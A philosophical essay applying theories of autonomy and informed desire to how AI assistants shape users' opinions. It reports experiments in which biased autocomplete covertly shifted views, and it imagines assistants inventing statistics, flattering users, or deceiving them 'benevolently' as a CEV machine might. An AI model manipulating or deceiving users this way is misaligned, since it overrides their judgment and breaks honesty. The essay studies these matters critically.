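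Mele's extra requirement concerns control, and a person with conflicting desires can meet it. He describes a sprinter who is about to start when she hears a shout from the crowd and feels a faint, passing wish not to run. Pranksters have done this before, and she has decided to ignore them. Mele doesn't think this wish makes her any less autonomous with respect to her desire to run. He says things might be very different if she judged it best not to run and couldn't control her desire to start.

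Weimer thinks that Mele's requirement is still too weak. He imagines a second researcher with the same addiction, great willpower and access to good treatment, who could quit if she ever judged it best. But the drug has left her unable to think about anything else for long enough to form that judgment. So Weimer adds that a person must be disposed and able to review a desire rationally when new evidence calls for it. A person can meet this requirement without being able to drop her values at will. Martin Luther supposedly said of his religious convictions that he could do no other, yet they seem to have been his own. Weimer would doubt this if someone had shown Luther reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the Bible passages he relied on, and Luther had been unable to take it in.

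A similar thing could happen to someone who decides, knowing the risks, to talk to a chatbot every evening. She might have no complaint about how the habit began and still find after a year that she can't stop, or that she can no longer think clearly about whether she should. An evaluator who asked only about the history would miss the problem.

### Christman's reply and the piano

In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) defended the historical approach with small changes of wording. He extended it from desires to values, character traits and many other psychological states, whereas in 1991 he had left open whether the theory applied to beliefs. The wider scope is useful here because AI systems often change people's opinions. He also doubted that motivational defects belong to the theory of autonomy. He thought that even if someone could specify them without looking at a person's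 history, they would have more to do with positive freedom, a person's power to put her desires to good effect.

He admitted two remaining problems. One is that his theory contains a hypothetical test, and irrelevant accidents can affect what would have happened in the imagined situation. Whether Alice would have resisted if she had noticed the soothing may depend on whether one imagines her noticing it at breakfast, at the end of a terrible day, or in the company of a friend who hates chatbots. An evaluator can't observe what would have happened, and could choose, even unintentionally, the version that gives the verdict she expects.

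The other problem is that a person, such as Alice, might approve of a trait but not of how it arose, or the reverse. Christman says that he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques his teacher used on him. If he resisted those lessons at the time, the 1991 conditions suggest that his piano playing isn't his own, which seems absurd if he now plays every evening for pleasure. Conversely, someone may enjoy every minute of a friendly conversation but dislike the cynical person she has become by the end of it.

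### The 2009 version

In *The Politics of Persons* (2009) Christman revised the account again. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes the new conditions in full. They concern a characteristic of a person, by which Christman means her basic organising values and commitments, and they come to this:

1. She is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of the characteristic, with the social, bodily, emotional and cognitive abilities that this requires.
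2. She has the general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
3. Imagine that she reflected on it critically and at length, over a variety of conditions, in light of an adequate description of the historical processes that gave rise to it.
4. She would not then be alienated from it. That is, she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life, as told from the standpoint of her practical identity over time.
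5. Nothing that distorts reflection constrains the reflection in this thought experiment.

The first two are conditions of competence, which Christman called clearly incomplete. The other three are conditions of authenticity. A practical identity is, roughly, the point of view from which a person weighs values and understands who she is. Christman intends the five conditions together to be generally sufficient for autonomy.

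The new version handles the piano example better. The pupil has to be able to look back on his lessons, with an accurate idea of what they were like, and fit his playing into his life story, even if he didn't accept the lessons at the time. Most people who hated their lessons but love the instrument could do that. Requiring reflection "over a variety of conditions" also reduces the influence of passing circumstances, since a judgment that a person reaches only when she is tired or flattered doesn't settle the question.

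However, Weimer argues that the theory is no longer strictly historical, because whether the person would feel alienated depends on the mind she has now. He expects it to have trouble with the case that motivates historical accounts, in which two people have identical minds, one through an ordinary upbringing and the other through brainwashing. Christman could reply that the two might respond differently because they would be reflecting on different histories. But a sufficiently thorough brainwasher could also make his victim indifferent to where her values came from. The fifth condition helps only if this indifference counts as a distortion. To decide that, an evaluator needs the kind of independent view about acceptable influences that Christman's theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

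Christman wrote the 2009 conditions for organising values. Someone's religion or her devotion to her work is plainly such a value, and Alice's attitude to her health may be, but her opinion of fracking probably isn't. Applying the conditions to every small shift that an AI system causes therefore goes beyond their intended use, although the questions they suggest can still be worth asking.

### Why Christman asks for the absence of alienation

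Christman gave up identification because the word is ambiguous. It can mean merely acknowledging a desire, as the alcoholic acknowledges hers without claiming it, or wholeheartedly approving of it. He thought the first requirement was too weak and the second too strong. A man may wish he were less impatient and still be fully responsible for his impatience, which is as much his own as any of his other traits. If people's traits were their own only when they fully approved of them, hardly anyone would govern much of their own life, and well-meaning people would constantly have an excuse to overrule others.

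Alienation is a stronger reaction than failing to approve. Christman describes it as feeling constrained by a trait and decidedly wanting to repudiate it. It has to involve both feeling and judgment, so someone who on reflection finds her ambition a bit silly but feels at home with it doesn't seem to meet the definition. He thought that everyone has some inner conflict, and that accepting it with a little irony may even be healthy.

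This makes a practical difference to an endorsement test. Suppose an AI tutor has made a student more competitive, and when asked whether she approves, she says the trait is useful but not very attractive. She would fail a test that requires approval, but she passes on Christman's account because she does not want to get rid of the trait. His account only requires that people not reject a trait, and most people rarely reject one.

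### Quante's criticism

Michael Quante, a German philosopher, argues that Christman's account repeats an ambiguity that Christman himself had criticized. Christman sometimes writes of alienation and sometimes of deep alienation. If any degree of alienation ruins autonomy, his requirement is about as demanding as requiring wholehearted approval. If only deep alienation does, the requirement is very weak, because deep alienation leaves a person unable to present even a minimally settled sense of herself to others, and people can have serious complaints about what has happened to their values long before that.

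Quante distinguishes more possible results of self-evaluation than Christman does. A person may approve of a trait wholeheartedly or with reservations, reject it mildly or so violently that it damages her ability to act, judge that it doesn't matter, or leave the question open. Frankfurt and Christman agree about wholehearted approval and the most violent rejection, but neither says clearly how to treat the cases in between, which describe most people most of the time. Quante adds that Christman was attacking an unusually strict reading of Frankfurt. Frankfurt introduced wholeheartedness to stop the regress of higher-order desires, not to describe how people ordinarily govern themselves.

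He also questions the hypothetical reflection. The theory needs a standard by which the imagined person judges. If the standard comes from her own psychology, an influence that reshaped her psychology may already have determined the result. If it comes from general assumptions about what people would reject, the theory no longer takes account of her particular life, although Christman wanted it to. An evaluator who guesses how Alice "would" react, without asking her, has to choose between these two standards and will probably mix them.

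Quante's deepest disagreement with Christman is about rejection. He argues that a person who examines one of her traits and condemns it is exercising her autonomy, so it would be strange to conclude that she lacks autonomy over the trait because she condemned it. If something is wrong, it must be that she can't get rid of the trait or that hating it has disabled her. Christman can partly answer this, since he says that an alienated person is heteronomous, or ruled from outside, if she can't rid herself of the characteristic. In tests of AI influence, a user who says "I disown this" isn't always reporting a lasting injury. If she reads how an assistant steered her and rejects the opinion it gave her, she has governed herself rather well in doing so, though she still has a complaint about the steering.

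Quante proposes that people count as autonomous by default, unless someone can give sufficient reason for doubt in a particular case. This default replaces a list of positive conditions for autonomy. He doesn't think philosophers could ever list every possible challenge, and he bases the practice of treating one another as autonomous on trust. The default protects people from having to justify every change of mind to an examiner. It works less well against an influence that leaves no visible sign, because nobody has grounds to challenge the person's autonomy until someone investigates.

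### Mele's alternative: bypassing a person's control

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele developed his own theory, which doesn't depend on the person's verdict. He calls a person "compelled" to have a pro-attitude (a value, desire or preference) if she came to have it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, and the bypassing has left her practically unable to shed it. Those capacities include assessing and revising her values and identifying with values on the basis of informed reflection. She is practically unable to shed a value if her own psychology prevents her from creating the conditions in which she could drop it, and those conditions won't arise by themselves. If she is compelled to have a value, she does not hold it autonomously.

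Mele allows two exceptions. Bypassing doesn't count if the person arranged it herself, like the woman who hired a hypnotist to help her stop smoking. It also doesn't count if she has, or used to have, other attitudes that would support identifying with the new attitude, unless those are themselves unsheddable products of bypassing she didn't ask for. If someone secretly strengthened the generosity of a man who had always admired generous people, Mele's theory would not treat the result as compelled.

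A desire must meet both parts of the definition to count as compelled. A person who could shed an implanted whim in a week isn't compelled to have it, and neither is Luther, who couldn't give up his convictions but had reached them by thinking. Weimer finds one gap in the theory. The addiction specialist's own deliberation produced her craving, so it bypassed nothing and isn't compelled, and the theory gives no other reason to deny that it is autonomous. Weimer would close the gap by restoring Mele's earlier condition, that a person can shed a desire if she rationally judges it best to, and adding his own, that she is disposed and able to form such judgments.

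Mele's approach has an advantage when an influence changes both a person's desire and the values by which she judges it. An implanted value may be so central to her identity that she evaluates everything else by it, and then even her calm approval does not show that the value is autonomous. An evaluator following Mele would ignore the approval and examine how she acquired the value.

She would then have to decide what bypasses a person's control, which is hard in the case of conversation. Subliminal flashes clearly do, and an open argument with accurate premises clearly does not. If an assistant invents a frightening statistic about diet, Alice still reasons well, but from a false premise. This could arguably count as bypassing, since Mele's list of capacities mentions informed reflection, but a lie that a person has every chance to check is also different from an electrode. Flattery, constant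 availability and careful selection of true facts are even harder to classify.

### Telling her how it happened

Nobody can observe hypothetical reflection, but an evaluator can approximate it, and Christman's account justifies this measurement. The evaluator truthfully describes to the person how the change came about, removes what would distort their thinking, and asks whether they now disown the change. The answer is a proxy for the reflection in Christman's conditions.

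To remove distortions, the evaluator should at least avoid asking while the person is exhausted or anxious to please, and should not let the assistant that influenced the person conduct the interview. The evaluator should ask more than once, when the person is in different moods and company, because Christman wants the person's judgment to hold under a variety of conditions. The evaluator should also ask about the trait and the process separately, or the piano player's resentment of his teacher will be recorded as a rejection of his music. The answer options could follow Quante's distinctions, so that "I don't like it much, but it's mine" is recorded separately from "I want this out of my head".

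Describing how the desire was formed is the hard part. For a few months of conversation with a chatbot, the description would have to include what the assistant told the person, which of those claims were false, and what it left out that a fair adviser would have mentioned. The transcript contains only the first of these. She would also need to know why the assistant answered as it did: what instructions it had from the company running it, what its training rewarded, and how it used what it remembered about her. Alice might reread every message and find only kindness. The fact most likely to change her mind is that training rewarded the assistant for satisfying her, and that fact does not appear in the conversation.

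A person can't tell by introspection how much a conversation changed her, so she needs a record of what she thought before, and preferably some idea of how much people who didn't use the assistant changed over the same months. The description should also include her own part, including what she asked for, which suggestions she turned down, and what else was going on in her life, because leaving this out makes her seem passive.

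It should also explain how the influence worked, which researchers often can't do yet. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), earlier studies had established that writing with biased AI suggestions changes what people write and think, but researchers still lacked a detailed understanding of how this happens as new ideas enter a text.

A complete description of how a desire was formed would be too long to read, so someone has to choose what to include, and that choice also influences the person. "The software manipulated you into this opinion" and "the software suggested some arguments and you found them convincing" could both be fair summaries of the same interaction. An evaluator could have a critic and a defender of the system each write a description, and check whether the person gives the same answer after reading either. If her answer changes, the test has measured the effect of the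 descriptions rather than her view of how the desire was formed.

### An experiment with biased writing suggestions

Two experiments show how far ordinary disclosure falls short of this. An earlier study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to argue for one side. The assistant changed the opinions in their posts, as rated by independent judges, and their answers to an attitude survey afterwards.

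Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues then tested whether a warning would help, and published the results in Science Advances in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 participants wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggested phrases of about 24 words as they typed, which they could accept with the tab key. The researchers had instructed GPT-3.5, which generated the phrases, to favour testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. All participants then answered a survey that hid the key question among unrelated ones.

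People who were given the biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so people were not just learning the case for testing. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Those people may differ from the rest in other ways, since they chose not to accept any, but the finding counts against the idea that people were merely defending text they had let the software write.

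In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks before the writing task. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Attitudes again moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not change. The researchers warned some people beforehand that the tool was biased and told others immediately after they finished, but neither measure reduced the shift.

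Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them. About three-quarters of those who had its help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Few of them, then, were attending to the process, so under the 1991 conditions the evaluator must again ask what they would have done if they had been.

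The researchers don't know why the suggestions worked, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that they had not designed the experiments to find out. She mentioned three possible mechanisms. People may have adjusted their stated attitude to match what they had written, to avoid the discomfort of inconsistency. They may have inferred their own opinion from reading their essay. Or the AI's arguments may have been easier to recall during the survey. A participant might be happy to learn that she had a few new arguments fresh in her memory, but unhappy to learn that she had inferred her view on the death penalty from sentences a machine had started. A debriefing that mentions only the bias doesn't tell her which of these happened, so it isn't an adequate description in Christman's sense, and nobody could yet have given her one.

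Under Mele's definition, these shifts would probably not count as compelled. The suggestions may well have bypassed some people's control, since few noticed their influence. But there is no sign that participants are practically unable to change their minds about fracking later, and the researchers measured only short-term effects. It is unknown whether years of biased suggestions across all of someone's email would produce attitudes that are harder to shed.

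### A shift that survives disclosure

Participants kept their new attitudes after learning in the debriefing that the tool was biased, but this does not show that they met Christman's condition. The survey measured what they thought about the topic, not whether they would disown that view once they knew how they had come to hold it.

Four participants might each move from 2 to 3 on felons' voting rights and still be at 3 after the debriefing. The first reconsiders the arguments and decides they are good. The second doesn't much care where the view came from. The third is angry and wants her old opinion back, but the software's arguments keep occurring to her whenever she thinks about the subject. The fourth doesn't believe the tool had any effect on her. Only the third is alienated from her new attitude, and she resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict more than someone who has been persuaded.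 The first two pass Christman's test. The fourth hasn't taken it, because she rejects the account of how her attitude was formed that she was supposed to reflect on. The number of participants who denied any influence suggests that her case is common.

If attitudes had returned to their old level, the result would have been just as ambiguous, because some people might have been rejecting the influence while others might have been giving the answer the researchers seemed to want. A group's average can also stay the same while some members move back toward their old attitudes and others move further away.

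The second experiment came close to allowing a better test, because the researchers already had each person's earlier opinion. They could show a participant her original rating beside her new one, along with the suggestions that had appeared while she typed, and ask whether she wants to keep the new view. If she wants to drop it, they could ask again a month later to see whether she managed to. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, does something similar himself. He told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that he knows the seed of the idea is his.

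## Full-information accounts: a better-informed version of the person would want it

Suppose Alice's taste for fast food has an innocent history, and she knows that history and wholeheartedly approves of the taste. She could still be wrong about what the food will do to her, and if so, getting what she wants will be bad for her. Full-information accounts address this kind of mistake by holding that what is good for a person is what she would want, or want herself to want, if she were fully informed and reasoning well. They concern what is good for her rather than whether her desires are her own.

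Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, introduces the idea with ordinary changes of mind that nearly everyone would count as progress. A thirsty man stops wanting the liquid in his glass when he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged no longer wants this after learning that the man is the defence attorney and not the accused. In both cases, the new information seems to have improved the desire.

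### From Sidgwick to Railton

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is whatever he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of all the actions open to him. John Stuart Mill had already proposed a similar test. According to *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009), Mill's test says that if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option does more for her well-being.

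In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt defined a rational desire as one that would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they bear on what she wants. He relied on the psychology of learning, according to which people pick up many likes and dislikes by association and can lose them the same way. For example, a woman whose parents sneered at shopkeepers may dislike the thought of running a shop, but her dislike would probably weaken if she often pictured what a shopkeeper's days are really like. Brandt accepted the awkward consequence that a desire counts as rational if it is so deeply rooted that no exposure to the facts would shift it. That would seem to include a craving that a hypnotist had implanted firmly enough.

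Brandt's test also concerns what a person would want for herself once she had the facts, and having the facts changes what she needs. On the forum LessWrong, the user crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for him to look up the screening times, but a fully informed version of him would already know them and have no wish to look them up.

The gap widens when the informed version has had experiences that the actual person lacks. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) imagines an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving theorems. The informed self may want to spend his evening on a hard problem, but that has little bearing on how the labourer should spend his.

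Peter Railton's solution was to make the informed self an advisor. Railton (1986) argues in *Moral Realism* and a companion essay that a person's good is what his fully informed self, free of errors in reasoning, would want his actual self to want in his actual circumstances. Philosophers now call this informed self the ideal advisor. For example, a fully informed Alice might cook superbly and want to spend three hours every evening making dinner, while the actual Alice comes home tired and can barely fry an egg. If the informed Alice's desires for herself set the standard, the actual Alice's good would include dinners she can't cook. As an advisor, the informed Alice would want her to want something she will make, such as soup and a salad.

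### Why not just use her actual desires?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a basic objection to all these theories. People put new batteries in a watch because there is a correct time, and a watch with weak batteries may fail to show it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, new batteries couldn't make it more accurate. Enoch argues that improving a person's desires with information likewise makes sense if her good is independent of her desires and they only track it. But these theories hold that her informed desires make things good for her. He concludes that their defenders' only reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones is that actual ones give obviously wrong results.

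Sobel replies with an ice-cream test. To find out which flavour a person likes best, a tester would have her cleanse her palate between tastes, check that she was equally hungry for each one, and vary the order. These precautions ensure that she reacts to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used beforehand, and they don't presuppose that one flavour is really the best. Information about an option serves the same purpose, because a person who is badly mistaken about what an option would be like has not yet reacted to that option.

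This seems a good answer to Enoch, at least for tastes. It also clarifies the purpose of information for an evaluator, which is to give the person an accurate idea of what she is choosing. The answer is harder to apply to choices between whole ways of life, because nobody can sample each of them.

### Learning what very different lives are like

Fifteen years before he defended informed desires against Enoch, Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the full-information approach is unworkable. He did not see how one person could come to know what all her possible lives would be like.

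The better-informed version of the person might learn from reports about lives the person hasn't lived. Sobel holds that this isn't enough, because people can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them. A careful description of raising a disabled child or of religious devotion will probably leave out much of what makes those lives good or bad for the people who live them.

She might instead live all the lives, one after another. But experiencing one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. Someone who has been famous can't then find out what a quiet life is like for a person who has never been famous, because she will miss the attention or be relieved that it has stopped. Each life would have felt different if she had lived the lives in the opposite order.

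Sobel therefore considers a version with amnesia, which he thinks is the most plausible. The person lives a life, forgets it, lives the next one without prejudice, and at the end recovers all her memories at once. He doubts that this would work either. Suddenly remembering a life after thousands of others have shaped her point of view may be very different from living it, so she might misjudge it. The experience might also drive her mad. A defender can stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps nobody enough like the actual person to speak for her would.

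Sobel has two further objections. First, even a fully informed person's outlook changes over time, so she has a different ideal advisor at each moment, and these advisors may disagree. Second, an advisor who has known the best lives might look at her actual self as most people would look at themselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead. That verdict would reflect the contrast between the two lives more than the quality of the actual one.

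The most promising reply to these objections is to stop requiring a perfect judge. Nobody needs to have lived both lives to know that a year in a job she enjoys would be better for her than a year in prison. Where equally well-informed versions of a person disagree about two lives, a defender can say that neither life is better for her than the other. This reply keeps the theory for lopsided comparisons but gives up a good deal, since people mostly want advice about close ones, such as whether to have children or emigrate.

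### Whether she has reason to listen

People often think they could choose well if they knew what each of their possible lives would be like. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) calls this the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view", which would include the viewpoints a person would have in living each of those lives. She argues that nobody could occupy it, and that a person might not care about the wishes of someone who did.

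Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, illustrates both arguments with the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor must have empathy to understand how that feels to them, and might then want her to be kinder. But if the woman has no empathy herself, the advisor's wish may matter as little to her as a chocolate-lover's wishes matter to someone who hates chocolate. Rosati thinks a person's good has to connect with something she can care about, so this is a serious problem for the theory.

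Suppose the advisor has to compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, she must already be a certain kind of person. In Norlin's summary, someone who could appreciate both from the inside would be such a chameleon that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

Rosati doesn't think the first argument is decisive. She allows that the advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as the advisor's standpoint addresses the concerns that made the actual person want a better view of her options. If Alice is worried about her heart, she has a reason to listen to an Alice who knows more about hearts, however strange that Alice is in other ways. In a master's thesis on Rosati's objections, Beaulieu (1997) adds that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. The woman who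 lacks empathy may still wish she were a better friend, in which case an empathetic advisor does address something she cares about.

Norlin's own reply is to weaken the condition so that the advisor knows everything the actual person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. The actual person would probably recognise such an advisor. But a woman too narrow-minded to grasp a better life would get an advisor with the same limits, and Norlin doesn't explain how such an advisor could help her.

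### The same facts, put differently

In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), David Velleman pointed out that there is no single answer to what a person would want if she vividly represented the facts. She has to represent them in some medium, such as words or pictures, and different vivid and accurate representations of the same facts can affect her desires differently. This problem for Brandt's theory affects everyday tests as much as imaginary advisors.

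An evaluator could inform Alice about the risks of her diet by giving her a percentage, showing her a photograph of a blocked artery or having her spend an afternoon with a man recovering from a heart attack. All three could be accurate, yet each might affect her appetite differently. Full information would also include the smell of the burger. Presentation also matters in medicine, where people react differently to a treatment depending on whether they are told its survival rate or its death rate.

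Loeb raised related problems. A person would need many lifetimes to absorb all the relevant information, and her judgement may change each time she learns something new, so the result depends on when she stops. He also thought that a fully informed counterpart would be so different from the actual person that it is hard to see why the counterpart's motivations should matter to her good.

Sobel's ice-cream test suggests a partial answer to Velleman. A presentation is better the more accurately it conveys what the option would be like for the person choosing it. By this standard, the photograph of the artery is a poor guide to whether an occasional burger suits Alice, even though it is vivid and real. The standard doesn't clearly rank the percentage above the afternoon with the patient, because the percentage conveys how likely the illness is, while the afternoon conveys what it is like. A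 defender could add that something is good for a person only if she would want it under every accurate presentation. The theory would then give a verdict in fewer cases, but an evaluator could at least test whether a person wants the same thing under two or three presentations, which is far easier than having someone live several lives.

### From full information to enough information

Shemmer sets Sobel's and Rosati's objections aside and asks what should guide the advisor. An advisor who wants leisure for himself and a life of toil for his actual self may just be cruel, so his preference doesn't make toil good for his actual self. One could require him to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, so the theory would presuppose what it was meant to define.

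Shemmer bases a less circular requirement on the actual person's autonomy. Suppose a man is about to drink what he thinks is gin but is actually bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. His advisor wants him not to want it. Shemmer argues that it would be odd for the advisor to wish the man's desire would vanish for no reason the man could see. Giving the man all the advisor's knowledge doesn't help, because he would then be identical to his advisor, and the point of having an advisor was to keep the two apart. Shemmer concludes that the advisor can want the man to have only those desires he could reasonably adopt on learning that his advisor wants him to have them. At a minimum, someone the man has reason to trust must be able to see the justification.

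Many corrections meet this requirement. If the glass contains petrol, someone can show the man evidence of it, and he already wants to stay alive. But suppose he has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his advisor has tried vanilla and prefers it. No fact about vanilla connects it with what the man already wants, so Shemmer thinks the advisor has no justification to offer him. Many people would take the word of a version of themselves who had tasted both. Shemmer answers that this assumes a standing desire for pleasure, but theories based on desire were supposed to explain what pleasure and well-being are.

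Shemmer admits that the result clashes with common sense. He imagines going to a James Bond film because he is in the mood for action and hating every minute, when he would have loved a drama. The drama seems obviously better for him, but the Bond film was a good action film, so no information available beforehand could have justified changing his mind. In another example, a bigot's informed self spends two weeks on an island with a gay man and comes back without his prejudice. The bigot would conclude that the island had driven his informed self insane. Shemmer must therefore either reject the theory or accept a narrower idea of a person's good, which depends on what she wants now and on what publicly available information gives her good reason to want.

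The Bond film suggests that the narrower idea leaves out something real, but the idea is still useful for judging what AI systems tell people. If an assistant has told Alice that a burger contains a third of its actual calories, correcting the figure appeals to her existing wish to be healthy. If it tells her that she would love hill-walking if she became the sort of person who walks up hills, it may well be right, but on Shemmer's view that prediction alone gives her no justification for changing her desires.

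More recently, defenders have stopped requiring full information. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three views of what makes a person better off: satisfying her actual preferences, satisfying the informed preferences she can form with accurate information and considered judgement, or satisfying the ideal preferences she would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers. Fumagalli defends the second view and calls the third extreme and untenable. On his view, preferences can be informed and consistent to different degrees, and how much information a person needs can depend on who she is and what she is choosing.

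This retreat avoids the most far-fetched problems, since a person can read two good articles about her pension without having to live many different lives or risking madness. But it leaves open how much information is enough. Sugden and another economist, Ben McQuillin, argued that complete information and unlimited cognition are "inescapably normative", meaning that nobody can define them without assuming something about what people ought to care about. The same seems true of "enough information". Sugden has also argued that informed preferences may depend on context. Mary, who preferred whichever health plan the default had given her, might still do so after studying both plans carefully, in which case her informed preference would change with the default.

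### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to what a machine far more intelligent than people should aim at. He thought that if programmers gave it a list of moral principles, they would leave something out or get something wrong, and people might have to live with the mistake forever. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the machine should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together", and then act on those wishes where they agree.

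In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, what he would choose if he knew the facts, is for box B. Yudkowsky uses "extrapolation" to mean working out a person's volition from a model of their mind.

Three quantities describe how far an extrapolation can be trusted. "Spread" is how unpredictable its result is, "muddle" is how far the person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance because he would agree at once. Yudkowsky also imagines Fred deciding to murder Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve needs stopping, but his real motive is hatred, and he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred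 extrapolated to have less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky puts this at a medium distance because the actual Fred would need a lot of persuading.

Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky had changed his mind about part of it and noted in the text that it was already obsolete. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation, describes the proposal as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at such a machine.

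Some objections to ideal advisors also apply to Yudkowsky's proposal, but others are much weaker against it. As crazy88 and their co-author point out, Railton was defining a person's good, so his theory has to give the right answer in every case. Yudkowsky wanted a method of finding out what people value that is accurate enough to make the future go well. Such a method can still work despite some errors that would refute a definition.

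Sobel's objection about many disagreeing advisors applies to both. The two writers suggest answering it with a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different moments in her life and developing in different ways, and some of them would vote and bargain over what she values. Each version would live only one life, so no version would need amnesia, but members of the parliament could not compare their lives with all the others. If most of the possible lives drive people mad, a parliament chosen at random might have a mad majority. The writers also concede that the parliament may not escape the objection about being better off dead.

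Rosati's objection, that the actual person might not recognise the advisor's authority, is close to what Yudkowsky means by distance. He asks whether today's Fred would recognise any of the future Freds who had learned enough to help design an AI. When one person is helping another, he thinks the helper should extrapolate no further than the other person would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky is stricter here than many ideal-advisor theorists because he distrusts people's urge to run each other's lives for their own good. He doesn't apply this limit to a superintelligent machine, which he thinks calls for different precautions, though a person whom the machine overrules might reasonably want the limit to apply.

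A version of Velleman's problem arises in Arbital's example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help him is to work out what he would ask for if he learned that his preferences run in a circle. If his answer would vary widely depending on how someone explained this to him, Arbital suggests falling back on something simpler, such as letting him choose from all three at once. That is sensible for pizza, but there is no obvious simple fallback when the choice of explanation changes someone's moral or political view.

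Critics have also questioned whether human wishes would converge. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts the proposal among its precursors but doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the underlying idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help people discover. *Position* (2026) raises the separate worry that the machine would deceive actual people if it concluded that idealised people would endorse some benevolent deception. Similarly, a system could lie to Alice about her diet on the ground that a wiser Alice would thank it.

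### Correcting the facts and asking again

Nobody can consult an ideal advisor, but full-information accounts justify a proxy, in which an evaluator improves a person's information and sees whether her answer changes. The evaluator finds and corrects the person's relevant false beliefs, gives her balanced information about the alternatives, allows her time to think, and asks again. To follow Railton, the evaluator should ask Alice what she wants her tired, hungry self to want on a weekday evening, as well as what she wants for dinner at that moment.

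Here the evaluator tells Alice about food, health and the other ways she could eat, rather than describing how the change in her came about, as in the interview that fits Christman's theory. The reward that shaped the assistant's answers doesn't change how her diet affects her arteries, so it matters here only as a reason for her to doubt what the assistant said about them.

Political scientists have used a similar procedure for opinions on public policy. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample of people, bring them together to read balanced briefing papers, talk in moderated groups and question experts, and then survey them again. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a poll that brought more than 500 registered American voters together for a long weekend in 2019 to discuss five major issues. A control group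 answered the same questions but did not deliberate. Those who deliberated moved towards each other on many of the most divisive proposals and became less hostile to the other party.

The control group makes it unlikely that the news or the passage of time produced these shifts. But the participants received information, time to think, courteous company and a moderator who kept the discussion civil, and the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered. If the facts changed people's minds, the result is good evidence of what they would want with better information. It is less clear that they were better informed if they softened because they had spent a pleasant weekend with their opponents, though a defender of deliberation could answer that meeting opponents is a way of learning about them.

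Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tested a narrower kind of improvement. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, then showed them where their choices conflicted with the axioms of expected utility, the standard economic theory of consistent choice under risk. They presented the conflicts in steps small enough to make each one plain, and let the students reconsider. On average, the reconsidered choices fitted almost all the axioms better than the original ones. The exception was a principle connected with regret.

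If the students' first answers were slips, their revisions are better evidence of what they want. Such a slip is plausible for a student who hadn't noticed that she was answering the same question twice in different words. But some may have revised because they thought that a researcher pointing out an inconsistency was pointing out a mistake. The exception is reassuring because it suggests that they weren't accepting every principle they were shown. The procedure tested whether choices were consistent, and someone can choose consistently while believing a false statistic about pensions.

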